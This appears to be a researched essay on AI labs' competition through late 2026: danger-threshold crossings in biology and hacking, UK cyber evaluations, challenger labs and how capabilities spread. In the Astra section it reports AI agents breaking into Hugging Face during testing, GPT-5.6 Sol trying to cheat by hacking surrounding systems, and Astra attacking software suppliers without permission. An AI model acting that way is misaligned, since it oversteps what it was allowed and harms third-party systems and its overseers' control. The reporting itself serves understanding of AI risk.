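Danger thresholds are another way to measure who is ahead. The table lists the main crossings at OpenAI and Anthropic, with the time until a competitor announced something comparable. The companies define their levels differently, so "comparable" is a judgement in each case.

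| Announced | Model | Ability at issue | Safeguard | Time until a rival matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Might help people with basic training to make biological or chemical weapons | Filters on weapons requests, tighter security for the model's parameters | 8 weeks (OpenAI) |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Might help a novice to create a known biological threat | OpenAI's High safeguards for biology | Anthropic was 8 weeks earlier; Google issued a warning 2 weeks later |
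| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Might automate whole cyberattacks | OpenAI's High safeguards for hacking | None (Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day) |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Took over a simulated company network without help | Access for selected organisations only | About 3 weeks (GPT-5.5) |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems | Critical safeguards, including during development | Over 3 months; no rival result on the same UK test |

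The table shows gaps between announcements, and a lab may have had a model for months before announcing it. In late March 2026, for instance, Fortune (2026) described a leaked draft in which Anthropic called Mythos, then unannounced, "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". OpenAI was probably training GPT-5.5 at about the same time. The short gaps probably mean that the labs were working in parallel, and few of the gaps are long enough for a competitor to copy a finished model.

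### Biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard without having established that the model needed it. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was below the ASL-3 threshold, but staff could no longer show that Opus 4 was safely below it. Anthropic chose to apply the protections early and refine them before they became essential.

The ASL-3 filters are separate AI models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. They target the long, detailed help someone would need to complete a project, and don't block single facts that are easy to find, such as the formula of a nerve agent. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the filters.

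More than 100 security controls protect the model's parameters from theft. At least two people must approve access to the parameters, and the company limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. A large model's parameters take up so much space that copying them out under this limit would take a long time, giving security staff time to notice.

OpenAI followed eight weeks later with ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. The company likewise admitted in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence the agent had reached the High level. Its earlier models had been close to that level, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could add up to a large one.

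The test results were mixed. Staff at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, posed ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT Agent answered four, while OpenAI's previous model, o3, had averaged one and a half. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse requests, and rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. But ChatGPT Agent scored below the typical PhD scientist at correcting faulty laboratory instructions. The experts also found that it made mistakes that could waste months of a moderately experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

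Google DeepMind uses a third scale. It sets "critical capability levels" and places an early warning line below each one, so that it can prepare safeguards before a model reaches that level. On 1 August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the warning line for help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the warning line for hacking that spring. In November 2025 Google rated Gemini 3 Pro below all of its critical levels.

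Three labs warned about biological risks from their models within ten weeks, but none had shown that its model could really help a beginner build a weapon. The order of the warnings reflects the labs' caution as much as their models' capabilities, so a less careful lab with an equally capable model would not appear in the table.

### Hacking

The evidence on hacking is better, because testers can let a model attack a computer network and see what happens. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sets out three tests that a model must pass before OpenAI considers a High rating. The model has to solve professional-level hacking puzzles, break into web applications consistently, and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. OpenAI doesn't consider passing all three sufficient for the rating, partly because the simulated networks have no defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model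 to pass them all.

GPT-5.3-Codex narrowly passed the threshold for the High rating, and this was not a sudden leap in ability. On the puzzles, it only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which had missed the rating because it was not consistent enough. On the consistency test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, a difference of about one of the 34 challenges OpenAI ran.

OpenAI was not clearly ahead either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day and gave it no hacking rating because its policy had no hacking threshold. In the UK tests described below, Opus 4.6 later did better than any other model before Mythos Preview, including GPT-5.3-Codex.

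Mythos Preview was substantially better at hacking than earlier models. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulation called The Last Ones, in which an attacker starts with a foothold in a small company's network and needs 32 steps to take over all of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would take 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

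Anthropic had to improvise its safeguards. It kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations, a plan that depended on these defenders having a head start over attackers to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners in this programme, Project Glasswing.

The head start was short. On 30 April the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it also beat Mythos Preview on some of the puzzles. The institute concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

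OpenAI had matched what Anthropic announced in April, but later results showed that Anthropic had already improved on it. The AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and reported 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

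### The first Critical rating

OpenAI based its Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra on its own tests. Irregular, an outside company, also found a large improvement, though not on every test. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges that involved finding unknown flaws in real systems, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

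A Critical rating requires safeguards while the model is still in development, so it affected OpenAI's schedule as well as its product. Some weeks before the rating, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. OpenAI then paused some training, including Astra's, for two weeks to isolate its training systems and extend its monitoring. It held back a large training run for a future version until 28 August. At release, it offered Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

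OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems on its own initiative. It gave the model very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result the same month. In its simulations, Astra attacked the suppliers of its target's software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave, and good behaviour in one evidently doesn't carry over to the other.

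### The UK's hardest test

By autumn, The Last Ones was too easy, so the institute built a harder network called Zero Energy. The test results, published on 1 December 2026, are the best outside evidence about OpenAI's Critical rating. The network follows many of the defensive practices that experts recommend, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Building it took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

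| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after shelving version 6.1 over its safety results. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the model's true success rate were below about 78%. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

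The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models a head start. A member of the public could not expect the same result from using the released model against a company. These objections matter less for the rating, because a capability threshold concerns what the model can do without its safeguards. The institute considers its results consistent with a Critical rating for both models.

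The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI is alone at this level. The institute expects to test other labs' models later. Anthropic has released several models since Mythos Preview, and one of them might well solve Zero Energy too. If a rival took as long to match Astra as OpenAI took to match Mythos, it would have done so in September.

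### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic has a narrow lead in general ability. In November, Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had ranked first at the end of October. The three labs that most people named as leaders in 2023 are still at the front, and first place can change within a month.

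Anthropic probably leads in revenue as well. Its $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 exceeds the roughly $13 billion OpenAI took in during all of 2025. To match that quarter, OpenAI would have needed five times its average quarterly revenue from 2025, but its spending on compute only tripled.

The order is different for compute. OpenAI still spends more on compute than Anthropic does, though Anthropic would catch up in about a year if both kept up their recent growth. Google may have more chips than either, but it also needs them for its search engine and its cloud customers, including Anthropic.

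The 2023 lists therefore included the right labs but were worse at identifying what would set them apart. Citation counts favoured Meta, which has no model in the current top three, and could not capture Anthropic at all. xAI has the largest training run on record but made none of the five crossings, although size was supposed to show who would reach dangerous abilities first. Anthropic set off the first biological alarm and made the first big jump in hacking, apparently with much smaller models for the most part.

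## Well-funded challengers and what decides whether they catch up

Other companies have spent tens of billions of dollars trying to join the three leading labs. A newcomer has to raise capital, secure chips, hire people who have trained a large model before, complete a large run, and find revenue to pay for the next one. Among the challengers people watched in 2023, Inflection built a good model but could not find enough users. xAI completed the largest training run on record and is now part of SpaceX. Meta fell behind even though it had the money and chips throughout.

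A new company has no product, so its first investors mostly invest because of its founders' reputations. The company uses their money to buy or rent chips, which help it attract researchers, who want to work where they can run large experiments. Once the model is finished, the company has only a few months to earn money from it before better models replace it.

A newcomer also has to plan for growth in the largest training runs, which is about fivefold a year. To catch up, a company that needs 18 months to get from its first funding to a finished model must plan a run about 11 times (5^1.5) as large as the largest one when it starts. If it plans only to match the current leader, it will finish 18 months behind.

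### Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. In June 2023 the company raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and several technology billionaires, and announced a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips. Suleyman said Inflection would train models 10 times and then 100 times larger than GPT-4.

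The model ten times larger was realistic. If "larger" refers to training compute, and each H100 runs at 35% utilisation and costs $2 an hour, training it would have cost about $320 million and occupied the whole cluster for ten months. The model a hundred times larger would have cost $3.2 billion and taken the same cluster more than eight years.

In November 2023 Inflection announced a model trained with about 10^25 FLOP, half of GPT-4's compute. Very few companies had used that much compute, but Inflection had not attracted many users. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, looked into the business the following year. Its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* found that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was broadly as capable as many of its competitors but had a very small share of British visits to chatbots, and that the company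 had failed to increase or sustain its user numbers. Pi's selling point was emotional intelligence, which rivals could copy if customers came to value it. Inflection had barely begun to sell models to businesses, and none of the potential customers named a feature that made its offer more attractive than established suppliers' offers.

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and others, almost all of a team that NBC Los Angeles puts at 70 people. Microsoft also reportedly paid $650 million, half of what Inflection had raised nine months earlier, to license the company's technology. According to GZERO Media's *Microsoft’s Inflection deal gets a closer look*, this fee was how Inflection's investors would get their returns. Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft’s Inflection AI Staff Hiring* points out that Microsoft was already Inflection's cloud provider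 and a main backer of its competitor OpenAI. The deal left Inflection much smaller, with a less ambitious business, and the company has trained neither of the models that Suleyman promised.

The CMA treated the hiring as a merger because a developer's staff and their know-how are the core of its business. It allowed the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

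### xAI

Elon Musk's xAI relied heavily on owning chips. Its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, started in 2024 with 100,000 chips, four times as many as a training run like GPT-4's needed. In February 2025, less than two years after its founding, the company released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed five months later and set the record for training compute.

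According to TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026 at a valuation of $230 billion. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI early that year and went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that xAI's Memphis site had 670,000 AI chips by September and that Epoch AI modeled its capital cost at $48.7 billion. That cost is about 37 times what Inflection raised in 2023.

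SpaceX has had more trouble using chips than buying them. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1, its original data centre, to its newer ones. SpaceX instead rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. That $15 billion a year can pay for a lot of training, but it comes from renting to a competitor rather than from Grok customers.

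The models did improve quickly. In July 2026 Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50, up from two in early June. In August Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol and came just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Musk predicted that the next version, due within a month, would "exceed all current models".

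But Grok 4.6 had only caught up with what OpenAI was selling. OpenAI was already testing Astra, which it announced less than three weeks later, on 1 September. In October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. SpaceX's AI division is close behind them and has enough chips to stay there.

### Meta

Meta never had to worry about the first two steps. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute. Meta uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements for its social networks, and Epoch AI's first guess is that Meta's AI lab gets about half. That is still more than almost any start-up has, but Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed developers when Meta released them in April 2025.

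Meta then used its money to recruit. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The $100 million signing bonuses that Altman described that month were small sums for Meta. 卜, in *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌，与OpenAI、Anthropic形成三足鼎立*, cites a Reuters report that the company planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than a thousand times the size of one such bonus. Meta also assigned 3,000 of its engineers to build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which gave it training material that no outside supplier could sell to its rivals.

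The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and it scored 43 on the Artificial Analysis index. Three months later, version 1.1 scored 51, when the best models scored 59 and 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). In October, Meta unveiled Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, which it trained at Prometheus, a data centre of about one gigawatt. Wang called them "true frontier models", and Meta reported that they matched or beat the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, according to Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

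Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) also describes an experiment that helps explain why a challenger can look closer to the frontier than it is. Researchers tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on one set of tasks that resembled what the models had practised late in training and another set that did not. They varied how long each model could reason and compared its scores on the two sets. At the same score on familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model, the product of pretraining. A newcomer can therefore raise its benchmark scores fairly cheaply by training on similar tasks, but it seems to need a large pretraining run to do well on other tasks.

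In July the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that Meta would overtake Google within six months. With about a month left, that looks unlikely, because Google has a model in the top three and Meta does not. Even so, Meta went from a failed release to the edge of the leading group in about a year and a half. It had lacked people and direction, but had enough money to hire people and start again.

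### Amazon and the newer start-ups

Amazon also has money, data centres and chips, some of its own design. It has released its own models since 2023, but none has ranked with the best. In June 2024 it hired the founders of Adept, a struggling AI start-up, and licensed its technology, much as Microsoft had done with Inflection. Its main stake in frontier AI is its deal with Anthropic, which gives it influence over a leading lab. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that Anthropic could not remain a frontier lab if Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had to drop it.

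Several famous researchers have started companies since 2024. The table uses figures from FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, which also forecasts when each company will have a frontier model. FutureSearch counts a model as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index. An unreleased model also counts if experts and reporters credibly establish that it is as good. In October 2026 the fifth-best model on the Artificial Analysis index scored 54.

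| Start-up | Founder and date | Raised | Chips | Best score | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, June 2024 | About $8 billion | Priority access to Nvidia's next generation | No model released | April 2031 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | Rents from SpaceX for $150 million a month | 30 | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, February 2025 | Over $2 billion | At least 1 gigawatt from Nvidia, starting in early 2027 | 26 | January 2032 |
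| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, late 2025 | $1.1 billion | A large cluster on Google's cloud | No model released | October 2036 |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, August 2026 | First round not closed | Google's cloud | No model released | January 2038 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, late 2025 | About $1 billion | Very few | No model released | June 2039 |

Raising a billion dollars is now the easy part of catching up. Safe Superintelligence, with about 50 employees and no product, has six times the money that Inflection raised, but Anthropic spends more than that on computing in a single quarter. Reflection has grown much faster, from about 60 people to 230 in a year. But either Reflection or SpaceX can end the lease between them on 90 days' notice, which is only slightly longer than the 85 days or so that a training run like GPT-4's takes.

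The forecast dates are very uncertain. FutureSearch's range for Safe Superintelligence runs from November 2027 to July 2039, and its ranges for four of the six companies extend to "never". Silver and LeCun also doubt that language models are the way to human-level AI, so an index of language models may be slow to reflect any success they have.

Someone can reasonably invest in these companies without expecting progress in language models to stall. Inflection's investors got money back from a company that never led, and FutureSearch thinks Thinking Machines could become a great business without reaching the frontier. FutureSearch therefore goes too far when it concludes that anyone who invests in these companies must expect a stall, since otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic would build superintelligence first.

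### What forecasters expected

*How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) opened on the forecasting site Metaculus on 17 May 2023. In an early snapshot, 27 forecasters had a median of 5.2 labs, with half of the forecast probability between 3.8 and 7.0. By late 2025 there were 67 forecasters and the median had risen to 6.

The questions in this series used training compute to decide which labs to count. Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, a copy of a related question on another forecasting site, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the frontier labs of April 2023. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would join them if their training compute grew about tenfold.

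A lab could qualify as a frontier lab without matching the leaders. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) resolved "yes" on 6 September 2023, presumably because a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B that day. Its developers trained the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4. A similar question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), resolved "yes" in May 2024.

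Six was a reasonable forecast of how many developers would have compute comparable to the leaders', since Epoch AI compares five such developers. It is too high if only developers competing for first place count, and too low if 10^25 FLOP is enough, because 12 organisations have now passed that. The list of likely entrants was less accurate than the number. Of the four labs on it, only Meta has come close to the frontier with its own models, and the list omitted xAI.

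Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) asked how many labs would lead within two years of their founding. In late 2025 forecasters gave a 45% chance to two or three labs and 40% to none or one. By June 2026 they had become more pessimistic about newcomers, giving 50% to none or one and 33% to two or three.

These odds depend heavily on what "leading" means. A 2023 list of AI forecasting questions defines a leading lab as one that has, in the past two years, completed a training run using at least 1% as much compute as the largest ever. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $8 million on rented H100s. Many start-ups could afford that, so forecasters who expect at most one new leader are probably using a stricter standard. xAI met almost any standard based on compute when it released Grok 3, but it took about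 three years to come close in ability.

### Would anyone replace the leaders?

If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic stopped and challengers soon took their place, stopping would only delay a dangerous model. People worried about AI risk argued about this online in December 2023.

Some people thought that other developers were unlikely to replace the three labs. The labs' founders had believed in artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work, when the idea was taboo and there was little money in it. Such a project needs talent, billions of dollars, and leaders who can organise a large staff around a distant goal, all in one place. These sceptics compared it to the Manhattan Project. If the United States had shut that down before others realised that a bomb was possible, it might have been a very long time before anyone else tried. They also pointed out that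 Meta had not matched GPT-4, and that Inflection planned only to make language models bigger, which they considered mostly safe. They thought general intelligence might take a few decades longer without the three labs.

Their opponents doubted that any technology depends on so few people. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, narrowly beat a competitor to the patent office with the telephone. They argued that modern AI had arrived about as early as the chips allowed, so someone would build it as long as Nvidia kept selling chips. Staff from the closed labs would start new ones, and investors who had waited over ten years for Uber to make a profit would fund them. They added that closing a lab out of fear would show every government how powerful the technology was. The first group replied that the staff would scatter across many small companies, all competing for the same investors and each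 slower than the lab they had left.

The first group was right about Inflection, which lost nearly all its staff three months later. But it was wrong to expect that bigger language models would be mostly safe. Developers built the models that crossed the danger thresholds of 2025 and 2026 by scaling up language models and then training them further with reinforcement learning. xAI and Meta got within months of the leaders with the same approach, whether or not they had the founding vision that the first group thought essential.

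The newer start-ups provide some evidence for each side. Researchers do leave the large developers, as Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI and Silver and Dean left Google, and investors do fund their new companies. But the models these companies have released so far are well behind the top five, as one would expect if small companies with scattered talent are slow.

This record doesn't directly test how much a halt by the leaders would have delayed challengers, because the leaders never stopped. Challengers hired the leaders' staff, saw from the leaders' products which methods worked, and could point investors to the leaders' revenue. They would have been slower without these advantages, though it is hard to say by how much. But GPT-4 was already public in December 2023, and 14 months later xAI had trained a model with more than five times its compute. My best guess from the record is that a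 halt in December 2023 would have delayed challengers by a year or two, and a delay of decades looks very unlikely.

Both sides agreed that restricting the chip supply would slow AI more reliably than closing labs. Anthropic's lease on Colossus 1 supports this view. If Anthropic stopped training models and gave up the lease, the chips would still be in Memphis, and SpaceX could rent them to another developer.

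## How a capability spreads after the first developer reaches it

The cost of training a model of a given quality keeps falling, so a developer that cannot afford to train a frontier model can often afford to train one as good as last year's best. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) used this trend to explain why the biggest spenders reach new abilities first and why other developers reach them soon after. Some developers with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute now trail them by a few months, a shorter lag than falling costs alone would predict, so they probably also benefit from the leaders' own work.

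### The access effect and the performance effect

Suppose a developer spends i dollars on training compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations, b, the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance, p, of the finished model:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues call the combined function compute efficiency. They use "performance" to mean something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts the next word, and "capability" to mean something the model can do in the real world, such as writing working code.

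Both hardware and algorithms improve over time. The number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. The cost of training one image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or almost fourfold a year.

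These improvements reduce the cost of reaching a given performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). They also let developers get more performance from a given budget, so every developer's models get better (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual does, the large investor's models are far better than X requires. If X is dangerous, a few large developers will therefore usually encounter it first, but the number of people who could misuse it keeps growing.

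The leader's advantage shrinks if better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a larger budget now gains almost nothing on this task, and smaller developers can catch up.

The basic argument assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that none of these assumptions holds. Large investors raise their budgets faster than others, keep their best algorithms secret and sometimes design their own chips, which extends their lead. Paid access, public release and theft reduce that lead by giving people access to models they could never have afforded to train.

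### What a $100 million capability costs later

If a capability first costs $100 million and its cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will cost about $11 million after two years and $4 million after three. Suppose a dozen organisations can pay the original price, and their number doubles each time the price halves, which is roughly how the sizes of large companies are distributed. The table compares this case with one where the cost falls to a sixth each year, which is closer to recent measurements.

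| Years later | Cost at 3× a year | Able to pay | Cost at 6× a year | Able to pay | What $100 million buys at 6× a year, in original prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 12 | $100 million | 12 | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | 36 | $17 million | 72 | $600 million |
| 2 | $11 million | 108 | $2.8 million | 430 | $3.6 billion |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 324 | $460,000 | 2,600 | $22 billion |

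The last column shows the performance effect for a leader that never raises its budget. Actual leaders have raised theirs three- or fourfold a year. A leader that quadrupled its budget every year would have 64 times its original budget after three years, and could buy what would have cost $1.4 trillion at the start.

The numbers of organisations in the table are upper limits, since many that can afford to train the model won't know how. OpenAI's final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of its spending on research compute in 2024. A follower that had to repeat the leader's experiments might therefore need ten times the sum in the table. If the cost falls sixfold a year, that would delay the follower by about 15 months.

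### How fast training costs fall

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then used the formula

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each family with one method at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore keep capability constant while ln(training compute) fell by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77. That means dividing compute by e^1.77, which is about six.

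The estimate is very uncertain. The yearly gain could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold, depending on which Llama family is used to set k. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, so the estimate best fits a follower that trains without using a stronger model. It covers only the number of operations, and cheaper chips would reduce the cost by a further factor of about 1.4 a year.

Other estimates vary just as widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance of a figure between two and fifty, and attributes much of the gain to better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post, notes that the cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has fallen about 600-fold. Over seven years, that is only 2.5-fold a year, including the gain from better chips.

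The fastest estimates come from measuring catch-up directly. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* takes a benchmark score, finds the models that reached it with successively less compute, and fits a line through them. Across different scores, the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. A commenter objected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 had inflated the results. Without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The estimates may still be too high, because later models may have had more training on the benchmarks, and those that reason at length shift some of the compute from training to use. Sixfold a year is a reasonable middle figure for a follower working alone, though one with access to the leader's outputs could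 go faster.

Smaller developers may gain less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as compute grows. One was the transformer, which in small experiments described by Epoch AI was 6 times as compute-efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

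### Published research and staff moves

In 2022 Ben Cottier of the research organisation Rethink Priorities studied how language models like GPT-3 had spread. He found that most developers that followed OpenAI built on published research step by step, and few set out to copy GPT-3 exactly. OpenAI's paper gave them much of the method and showed that the result was worth paying for. Their main obstacle, Cottier found, was compute, followed by expertise. Meta, which had both, shared a deliberate replica called OPT-175B with researchers in May 2022, almost two years after the GPT-3 paper.

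Leading labs have published far less since then, but knowing that something works still helps other developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information about how it worked. Several developers likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, perhaps a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

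Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute benefit overall when researchers change jobs, because researchers also move to richer labs. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A follower that learned a new method on the day of a rival's release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

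### Distillation

In distillation, a follower trains its own model on large numbers of answers from a stronger model. It has to pay for the answers, but it avoids some of the research and trial and error that went into the stronger model. In early 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, far more than the about 4 billion it took to distill DeepSeek-R1.

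How much a smaller model learns from a larger one depends on the subject. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 92.8% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a broadly capable model needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill, so someone who wants only one dangerous ability may not need a model that matches the leader's overall.

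A leading lab can limit distillation by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers, but it can't prevent distillation entirely if it sells the model widely. Even with distillation, a follower still needs its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons reliably across many kinds of tasks.

### Release and theft

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can use its capabilities without training a model themselves. Suppose a capability first takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training, as much as Grok 4 took. A consumer graphics card that manages 10^14 useful operations a second would do about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If the compute needed for that capability fell sixfold each year, it would be nearly seven years before one card could train such a model in a year, even ignoring the card's limited memory. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports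 that models small enough to run on a consumer card match the performance of frontier models within about a year.

*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on training compute would become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Downloadable models create a similar problem much earlier, because compute limits do little to control a model that someone has already trained and released.

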